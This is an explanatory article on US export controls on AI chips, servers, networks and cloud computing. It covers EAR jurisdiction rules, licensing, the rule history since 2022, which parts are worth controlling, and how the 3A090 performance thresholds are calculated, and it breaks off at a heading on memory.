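# Export Controls on AI Computing Infrastructure: Chips, Supercomputers, Networks and Cloud Services

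## What an AI data centre contains and how an export control works

Export controls on AI computing infrastructure are laws that limit who may obtain the chips, computers, network equipment and cloud services that companies use to build and run advanced AI. Most of them are American, and China is their main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The current series of rules began on 7 October 2022. BIS (2022) justified the first rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning, and monitor its own citizens.

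### The parts of a data centre, followed through one training job

Training an AI model means repeatedly running example data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer stores the training data on flash drives and hard disks, and software feeds it to the processors in batches. Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron and SanDisk (United States) and Kioxia (Japan) make most of the world's flash memory, and YMTC is the main Chinese producer. Seagate and Western Digital (United States) and Toshiba (Japan) make the hard disks.

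AI chips, also called accelerators, do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs in the United States, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. None of the four owns a chip factory. TSMC makes most of their advanced chips in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. China's leading alternative is Huawei's Ascend line.

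An AI chip processes data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and BIS added certain kinds to its controls in December 2024. The amount of HBM limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store pending adjustments to the parameters and running averages of earlier adjustments. The resulting 16 terabytes would require 84 chips with 192 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results.

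The chips sit in servers. A typical AI server holds eight of them, along with general-purpose processors, ordinary memory and network cards. Operators mount servers in racks, which are tall cabinets with shared power and cooling. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as a unit. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, connects 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble a large share of the world's AI servers. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro are US suppliers, and Lenovo and Inspur are the big Chinese ones.

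No single chip holds the whole model, so the chips exchange results at every step over links called the interconnect. Inside a rack these are mostly short copper connections. Between racks the data goes through switches and optical fibre. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia is a major supplier of this equipment too, partly through Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. Broadcom, Arista and Cisco are the other large American suppliers, while Chinese firms, including InnoLight and Eoptolink, make many of the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At intervals the job copies the parameters back to storage so that it does not lose weeks of work if a server breaks.

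Long-distance links bring data into the building and carry the finished model to other data centres, where customers use it. Some developers also spread one training job over several sites. Ciena (United States), Nokia (Finland), and Huawei and ZTE (China) sell the equipment that sends data over these links. SubCom (United States), Alcatel Submarine Networks (France), NEC (Japan) and HMN Tech (China) lay the undersea cables.

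The developer may own none of this, because cloud providers rent out the whole installation by the hour. Large American providers include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and large Chinese ones include Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. A customer can train a model on chips in another country without possessing any chips, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access.

### How American law reaches a server made in Taiwan

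Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server around eight Nvidia chips, all made by TSMC in Taiwan, and sells it to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The goods never enter the United States. Whether BIS can regulate the sale depends on whether the server is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, lists several ways an item can be. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is every US-origin item anywhere in the world. It is harder to determine whether foreign-made goods like this server are covered.

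One test for foreign-made products is the de minimis rule, which compares the value of the controlled US-origin parts with the value of the finished product. For most destinations, including Malaysia, a share of 25 per cent or less keeps the product outside the EAR on this test. For a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent. A $400,000 server with $60,000 of controlled US-origin parts has a share of 15 per cent, so this rule would bring it under the EAR if it were shipped to Iran but not to Malaysia. The server's Nvidia chips would not normally count towards the US share, because TSMC made them in Taiwan. Some products, including certain high-performance computers that contain controlled US-origin semiconductors, fall under the EAR however small the US share.

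The foreign direct product rule closes most of the gap left by the de minimis calculation. It is based on the tools and know-how used to make a product rather than the parts inside it. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is among the listed advanced chips and computers and is either the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as chip-design software, or made in a plant whose major equipment is itself the product of such technology. Every leading chip factory outside China meets the plant condition because it has American etching machines.

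The rule also has a geographical condition, which BIS has widened twice. A summary by Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, shows that in October 2022 the rule applied only if the maker or seller knew that the item, or a product containing it, was bound for China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the condition to more countries. By April 2026 the rule covered advanced chips and computers bound for anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the system in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Taiwanese server is therefore subject to the EAR.

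The law has three names for moving it:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, so the sale from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the Malaysian buyer later sold the server to a neighbour, or kept it but put it to a different use, that would count.

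Stopping places do not matter. A server that passes through Malaysia on its way to Shanghai is, in law, a reexport to China.

### Item, destination and user

Not every item subject to the EAR needs a licence, so the seller next looks up the server on the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of items that may need one. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security) and the letter gives the type of item, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. The 2022 rule created 3A090 for high-performance chips above set limits and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Some servers fall under other entries because they have encryption functions, and since 2023 those entries have covered the powerful ones in a paragraph ending in "z". An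 item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own is labelled EAR99 and can go to most buyers without a licence.

The server in the example falls under 4A090 or a "z" paragraph, so the seller must check the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. From late 2023, exporting advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 required a licence, except for some close partners of the United States. Malaysia was in none of these groups. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, with compliance due from 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would rescind and replace the rule. So for most of this period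 an ordinary Malaysian company could buy the server without a licence.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of goods to users or places that the law does not allow. (The document uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and someone files the necessary reports. The Malaysian buyer in the example is locally owned, so the Taiwanese seller needs a licence.

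End-user controls require a licence because of who will receive an item, even if its destination alone would not require one. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies, institutes and individuals. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. It added another 140 names in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Listing can also affect hardware that a company already owns. A software key that unlocks a machine or renews its use has the same classification as the machine, so a company listed after buying one may need a licence for the next key.

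A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend listing to firms in which listed entities own half or more. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For advanced chips, though, a separate test has covered many of the same purchases since 17 November 2023. It requires a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company takes delivery. If the Malaysian data-centre company belonged to a Chinese group, the seller would have needed a licence long before November 2026. Some exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had revised it. Guidance of 31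 May 2026, described in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, confirmed that the requirement remained fully in force. *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie, traces it to the end-user control of 2023.

End-use controls depend instead on what an item will be used for. Since 2022 a seller has needed a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled items if they will go into a supercomputer in China. These controls generally apply only if the seller knows of the use, but the EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. A Taiwanese seller who deliberately avoided asking about the Malaysian firm's customers could therefore still be found to have the required knowledge.

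### Licences, and the case of rented computing

A licence is BIS's permission for one or more specific transactions. Some sellers can instead use a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. The 2023 rule created one for certain advanced chips, called Notified Advanced Computing, whose main condition is that the exporter must notify BIS first. Other sellers must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, there is no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to grant it. From 2022, this last policy applied to most applications for advanced chips for China. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. The conditions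 in the Federal Register (2026) include advance testing of every shipment by an independent laboratory and a cap on sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

These concepts all describe things that move or change hands, so they fit rented computing badly. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the Taiwanese server could therefore lawfully rent time on it in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule narrows this opening by requiring a licence for chips if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. In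 its announcement, BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring protection against remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

### The American rules since 2022

BIS has made most of these changes through interim final rules, which take legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies objected to this in 2022. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the first rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the definition of a controlled chip. It conceded less on timing, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and chipmaking equipment. That argument is reasonable for goods that buyers can store, but the result is a body of law that changes often and sometimes reverses earlier changes. As of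 5 December 2026, the remote-access rule is the latest of these rules, and comments on it are open until 19 January 2027.

| Date | Measure | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First advanced computing rule | Creates 3A090 and 4A090; requires licences for China; adds a supercomputer end-use control and two foreign direct product rules | BIS |
| 25 October 2023 | Revision of the 2022 rule | Redefines controlled chips; covers more countries; adds the headquarters test, in force from 17 November | BIS; Baker McKenzie |
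| 2 December 2024 | Memory and chipmaking rules | Adds certain HBM, two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and 140 Entity List names | BIS; Squire Patton Boggs |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Sets worldwide licensing for advanced chips and some AI model weights; BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it | GAO; Morrison Foerster |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Extends Entity List terms to firms at least half owned by listed entities; under suspension until 10 January 2027 | BIS |
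| 15 January 2026 | China review policy | Moves certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Federal Register |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on headquarters | Confirms that firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau need a licence anywhere | Greenberg Traurig |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Adds a data-centre end-use control and licences for five more countries; formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |

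## Choosing which parts to control

An official who wants to keep advanced AI from a foreign military could restrict chips, server racks, network cables or rented cloud computing time. Each restriction costs exporters money and gives enforcement officers more to monitor, so there is good reason not to restrict everything. The choice depends on what the controls should prevent and whether they can be enforced for a given item.

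### The military purpose

When BIS revised the chip rule in 2023, it was still concerned about weapons, military modernisation and surveillance, and it named AI and exascale supercomputing as ways the hardware could contribute to them. (An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion calculations a second.) *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, lists more specific uses drawn from the revised rule, including autonomous combat systems, target recognition, battlefield awareness, cyber attacks, planning and logistics. Some of these uses need far more computing than others.

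Public evidence of commercial chips doing such work is limited. Armed forces rarely disclose what runs on their computers, and two of the better-documented cases involve weapons simulation rather than AI. One occurred after the United States relaxed its computer controls in January 1996. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), 17 high-performance computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

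The other case, the 2015 listing of four Chinese organisations, is closer to the present concern. The organisations were a military university and three national supercomputing centres, and the machines at issue were Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. Tianhe-1A contained about 7,000 ordinary commercial Nvidia GPUs, and Tianhe-2 used Intel accelerators. BIS published no evidence of the particular nuclear calculations it suspected.

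The controls may also be meant to keep the United States ahead in technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020) asked whether Washington wanted to keep weapons out of dangerous hands or to preserve its technological lead, and suggested that recent decisions pointed towards the lead. In its announcement of November 2026, BIS mentions American leadership and the worldwide adoption of American technology alongside national security. The purpose affects which items belong on the list. A control aimed at one weapon can be limited to the computing that weapon needs, but a control meant to protect a lead has no obvious limit, because the best commercial chip is always a candidate.

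### Tests from the supercomputer era

Officials faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when clusters of cheap microprocessors were catching up with purpose-built supercomputers. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford University study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), to find out where control stopped being practical. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), sets out three premises, all of which must hold if controls are to work:

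- Some problem of great importance to national security needs this level of computing, and without it people can solve the problem badly or not at all.
- A country of concern has the scientific and military ability to pursue the problem.
- The hardware has features that make effective control possible.

The first two premises can be false even for nuclear weapons. In 1998 the US Department of Energy studied how faster computers would help several nuclear programmes, and GAO summarised the results. The benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the test data available to check the simulations. China stood to gain most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. Russia would gain less because it had already done many tests. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple design, for which a personal computer was adequate, so controlling fast computers would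 have done little to stop it from building a first bomb.

To judge the last premise, the Stanford team looked at six traits of a computer: its power, how easily it can be upgraded, its size, the number made and sold, whether the maker sells directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. Most of these affect how easy the machine is to track. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), an earlier paper written with Russian co-authors, gives examples from both ends of the range. Cray Research had just over 300 of its main supercomputers in use, and each took considerable effort to install, so the company knew where they were. Chip companies made standard microprocessors in volumes of 100,000 or more, and a smuggler could pack tens or hundreds into a suitcase.

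The 1995 study defined "uncontrollable" partly by cost, as the point when tracking a computer would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. It put this point at about two years after a computer went on open sale, because by then owners were replacing early units and the maker might not know where the old ones had gone. Two years looks too short for AI chips. BIS still requires a licence to export Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to China, and old chips remain useful to a buyer who can get enough of them.

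GAO thought the study's evidence was poor. The team had not calculated the cost of control, and its cut-offs were loose. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. GAO's check of the market suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy the machines in question from foreign suppliers without restrictions. When the government relaxed the limits again in July 1999, GAO could not assess the decision because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The six traits are still useful for assessing a product, but they cannot be combined into a score.

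Ease of upgrading has become the most awkward of them. The Stanford team warned that owners could add processors to a machine after delivery, or link many small computers to work as one. GAO asked federal agencies for cases of countries secretly upgrading American machines in this way and received none. AI work, though, normally involves linking many chips, so any control on a single chip has to allow for buyers who make up for weaker chips by using more of them, even though this takes more electricity and time. By 1998, according to the follow-up study, hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

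### Hardware compared with software, data and services

An AI system also needs software, data and skilled people. Two years before the first chip rule, Viski and colleagues examined whether export controls could cover those instead. They found software hard to control because it crosses borders without passing through customs, and because the general-purpose programs underneath most AI systems were already widely available. Programs written for one application are somewhat easier to track. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that algorithms are hard to control legally because controls on technology generally apply only to information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it seldom meets this condition.

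Data is similarly hard to control. A training set can travel over the internet or on a thumb drive, and large ones are free online, although some technical data already needs a licence. Services are even harder to detect. An engineer can pass on know-how during a joint research project or while maintaining a customer's equipment, and companies had begun to sell AI itself as a service across borders.

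The team judged hardware a better target for controls. Researchers had estimated how much computing different AI systems need and which components supply it, and the Commerce Control List had covered high-performance computers for decades. The team also considered end-user and end-use controls, including "catch-all" rules for unlisted items. These controls block fewer harmless exports, but exporters find them unclear and prosecutors find violations hard to prove. Even a list entry based on use can be too broad. In January 2020, BIS restricted software designed to automate the analysis of geospatial images, but similar software is used in medical imaging and games.

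Even so, Viski and colleagues expected list-based controls on AI to be ineffective in most situations, especially where the real motive was economic. They objected that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, told officials to identify important new technologies, and so to start from the technology and look for the danger. Experts had traditionally started from a weapon and worked back to the parts it needed. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2018 on 14 fields of technology, more than 85 per cent of the responses concerned AI, and they suggested that writing controls for it would be very hard.

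The doubt is convincing for software and data but weaker for chips, because a list entry can describe a chip by its measured performance and customs officers can physically inspect it. Starting from the technology is still difficult, since nothing in a chip's specification marks the point at which it becomes a military problem. Officials must therefore choose a threshold, and the next section describes how BIS calculates it.

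The fullest case for controlling hardware came later, from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared computing power with data, algorithms and talent, and rated only computing power high on all four of these properties:

- **Detectable.** Large AI installations are conspicuous. Eight-chip servers of the Nvidia H100 generation draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so 20,000 chips need 2,500 servers and about 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and networks.
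- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time. A published algorithm has neither quality. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and compare their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure a country's AI talent with similar precision.
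- **Made by few suppliers.** TSMC's lead in advanced chips itself depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML produces.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the argument and adds two ways to get around controls: smuggling chips before they are installed and renting capacity in another country. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image may reveal a data centre but not what its owner is computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on the ability to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and to detect whether it moves on through a third country, but provide no way to do either.

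The older and newer tests seem to give opposite answers for an AI chip. It looks nearly uncontrollable on the Stanford traits because it is small, sells in very large numbers and often reaches the user through other firms, yet it looks ideal on the four properties. The tests differ because the four properties belong to different stages of a chip's life. Suppliers are few at the factory stage, and computing is easy to detect in a finished data centre. Between those stages, the chip is a valuable object that fits in hand luggage. A Cray supercomputer had no such stage because it left the factory as a complete installation.

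### The tests applied to eight parts

The main parts of the infrastructure are compared below as targets for controls meant to limit military AI. Governments also restrict some of this equipment for other reasons, such as fear of espionage.

| Part | Specific to advanced AI? | Easy to find and withhold? | Few suppliers outside China? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, at the top of the range | Hard one at a time, easier in large clusters | Yes, though Huawei is an alternative | Control the most powerful |
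| HBM | Largely | Small, but few firms can mount it | Yes, three | Control advanced types |
| Servers | Only those with AI chips | Fairly easy: heavy and power-hungry | Few chip designers, many assemblers | Control those containing controlled chips |
| Interconnect | Partly | Varies by component | Few for the fastest switches; Chinese firms make transceivers | Control only specialised parts |
| Long-distance fibre and broadband | No | Links are visible, their use is not | No, Chinese firms compete worldwide | Leave out |
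| Storage devices | No | Hard | Partly; YMTC makes flash memory in China | Leave off the list; restrict by user |
| Cloud computing | Yes, for large orders | Easy to cut off; hard to know the real customer | Few very large providers, many small ones | Control large-scale access |
| Cloud storage | No | Accounts are easy to close, files easy to copy | No | Control sensitive files, not capacity |

**AI chips** are worth controlling, even though individual units are hard to track, because they perform the computation that everything else supports. They are hardest to control at the middle stage just described, so chip controls also need good tracing.

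**HBM** is in some ways a better target. It is used mainly in AI chips and other high-end processors, and a loose stack is useful only to a firm that can mount it beside a processor, so there are few plausible buyers. Goodman and colleagues observed in 1994 that customised components are easier to control than standard ones because fewer are made, distribution is limited and substitutes are scarce. HBM has standard designs but otherwise fits that description quite well. Controlling HBM separately adds little once it is inside a finished AI chip.

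**Servers** are easier to trace than the chips inside them because an eight-chip Nvidia server weighs about 130 kilograms and needs a suitable building. But many companies can assemble one, and a server without AI chips is an ordinary office product. It makes sense to control servers that contain controlled chips, mainly so that exporters can't avoid the chip rule by shipping the chips inside servers.

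People disagree about whether to control the **interconnect** because it is both critical and ordinary. Goodman and colleagues analyzed the components of a 1990 Intel parallel computer. It used commercial processors, commodity memory and the same disks as most workstations. The hardest parts to obtain would have been Intel's own communications chips, which passed messages between processors. The nearest equivalents today are the fastest links and switches designed for AI clusters. Standard network cards, optical transceivers and cables are in general use, and Chinese firms make many of them, so a control broad enough to cover them would hurt sellers more than buyers.

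**Long-distance fibre and broadband** fail nearly every test. A training job spread over several sites needs fast links, but so do banks, hospitals and television services, and Huawei and ZTE can supply a Chinese buyer. An inspector who finds a cable cannot tell from that whether it carries AI data. **Storage devices** fail for similar reasons. A data centre needs them to train a model, but they are too common to control, and their makers sell too many through too many shops. Refusing them to a listed military laboratory is still reasonable, and Entity List rules allow this without putting every drive on the control list.

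For **cloud computing**, the tests give mixed results. A provider keeps the chips and can end a customer's access in minutes, which no exporter can do with a server it has shipped. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes providers as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. In 1994, Goodman and colleagues thought the arrangement least open to diversion was for foreigners to use government-run computers inside the United States or another NATO country. They also recognised that it is difficult to monitor which applications a remote user is running, a weakness that now worries BIS. A customer can also hide behind another company or split its work among providers. Control is worthwhile for large orders, where the provider has reason to ask questions and the customer has fewer alternative providers.

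**Cloud storage** is less suitable to control than cloud computing capacity. Computing capacity is scarce, and the customer keeps none of it when the provider withdraws access, whereas a storage customer may already have copied the files elsewhere. Empty space on a remote disk also has little military value. It makes more sense to control the stored content, such as restricted technical data, and Viski and colleagues note that the Commerce Department already had rules on how companies should store and encrypt it.

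These cases involve two conflicts. First, the parts that AI cannot do without include some of the most widely used goods in computing, so choosing parts by necessity conflicts with sparing civilian trade. Second, supplier concentration weakens if governments exploit it too heavily, because customers who are cut off have a strong reason to pay for a domestic replacement. Sastry and colleagues report concern that the controls were speeding up China's independence in chips, and the counterargument that China had been working towards it long before 2022.

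### The dual-use objection

Restricting an otherwise well-chosen item may be a mistake if most of its buyers are harmless. Early export controls covered goods with clear military uses, while AI, as CNAS (2023) observed, comes largely from the commercial sector. The same chip can help a hospital read scans or an army identify targets. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that the present controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials implement them efficiently. She writes that they could reduce American firms' foreign revenue and share of the world market, disrupt supply chains and strain relations with allies. Other countries can also retaliate, as China did by restricting raw materials for chipmaking.

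American law gives this objection some weight. When officials add controls on emerging technologies, the 2018 Act requires them to consider:

- how far the technology has developed abroad;
- what controls would do to its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread.

The Act also treats American leadership in technology as part of national security. A rule that shrinks Nvidia's research budget without slowing a foreign military would therefore fail by the Act's own standard. Cremean would still have BIS use controls, but she wants them narrow and wants regulators to keep reviewing the case for them as the technology changes.

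Narrowing a control after it is adopted can take years. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on common control lists, to cover software for breaking into computers. American companies protested so strongly that the US government withdrew its version of the rule. Negotiators did not agree on narrower wording with more exemptions until 2017, according to Viski and colleagues.

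Supporters of the chip controls reply that the list need only cover a narrow top tier of chips. In 2023, BIS described its approach as "calibrated" and focused on key, cutting-edge technologies. CNAS estimated in early 2024 that training a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. Few organisations buy on that scale, and the purchases are hard to hide. A high enough limit could exempt phones, office computers and most scientific equipment while still making the largest models much harder to train.

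The reply is weaker for several of the uses that BIS has named. CNAS found that leading specialised models, including those for recognising images, steering robots and writing code, needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips. Developers could also train them fairly cheaply on gaming GPUs, which the rules largely don't restrict. Target recognition probably falls into this group. To control it, BIS would have to track very small consignments and restrict consumer hardware, which would cause most of the civilian harm that a narrow control avoids. Controlling only the top tier is therefore easiest to justify where the danger comes from very large models or supercomputer simulations, and would do much less to stop a modest system built to find tanks in drone footage.

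## Setting the threshold for chips and memory

To control only the most powerful AI chips, BIS needs limits that an exporter can check against a product's specifications. It sets these limits using total processing performance (TPP), which is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density, which is the amount it can do per square millimetre of silicon. The limits are in entry 3A090 of the control list. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full entry.

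### The formulas and the limits

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. Engineers call each such step a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. The regulation defines TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Data sheets usually count two operations per step already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their TPPs together.

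Bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so both speeds give the same TPP. Without this adjustment, a switch to shorter numbers would look like a gain in computing power. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, criticise a popular estimate of GPU progress for this mistake. The estimate mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4, and its rate of progress is nearly double theirs.

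If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts. The exporter must also use the highest speed the manufacturer claims for "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia's recent GPUs can save work when at least two of every four values are zero, a feature called sparsity, and its brochures often list sparse speeds, which are twice the dense speeds.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and some chips contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. Manufacturers use these transistors in nearly all processes from about 16 nanometres down. Because dies with flat transistors are excluded, a designer cannot lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap one.

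| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that meets the conditions in any row falls under that row's paragraph. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers a middle range. Exporters of data-centre chips in the middle range may be able to use the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing.

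The next table applies the formulas to four Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds for dense 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has not published the area of the B200, which has two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, so its density is an estimate.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Result |
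|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Outside both |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | 8.0 | 3A090.a |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the 2,400 limit. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the chip would still fall under paragraph .b if its density reached 3.2, but it is only 2.9. Nvidia kept the density low by using the same large die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off.

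A better single-die chip was hardly possible within the limits. Current lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. At that size, a TPP of 2,400 means a density of 2.8, far above the 1.6 at which paragraph .b begins for chips of that power. Any single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more therefore needs a licence for China. A chip just under 2,400 needs a die larger than about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 has almost exactly this combination of TPP and die size.

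### From interconnect speed to performance density

The original rule of October 2022 controlled chips that had both processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It had no density limit. The interconnect condition singled out chips suited to large clusters, since someone using a single chip has little need for such fast links. The A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip, exceeded the first limit by only 4 per cent and exactly met the second.

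Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, Nvidia could exempt a product by slowing its links to other chips. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 cut from 900 to 400. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The slower links made large training jobs harder, requiring more engineering and sacrificing some efficiency, but did not prevent them. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data.

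BIS removed the interconnect condition a year after introducing it. BIS (2023) explained that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry specialists, and wanted a simpler calculation. The A800 and H800 then fell under 3A090.a on processing power alone.

BIS added performance density because a buyer could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by getting the same total from a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so the density would remain 19.4 and 3A090.a would still cover all four. 3A090.a also covers Nvidia's L4, a data-centre chip with a TPP of only about 1,940, because the L4's die of about 294 square millimetres gives it a density of 6.6.

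A designer can lower the density only by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, which is expensive. An H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 but does 15 per cent of the arithmetic. Nvidia designed two smaller chips for China at the same time. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, just below the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a density of about 5.2, but the density limits do not apply to it because its TPP, about 1,540, is below 1,600.

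That floor leaves a way around the rule. Ten chips with a tenth of an H100's processing power and area would each have a TPP of about 1,583, and none would need a licence under 3A090. They would be awkward to use, because more of the work would be moving data between chips, and each chip would need its own memory and connections. BIS could lower the floor, but it would then have to regulate many less powerful chips with no special value for large AI models.

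### Memory

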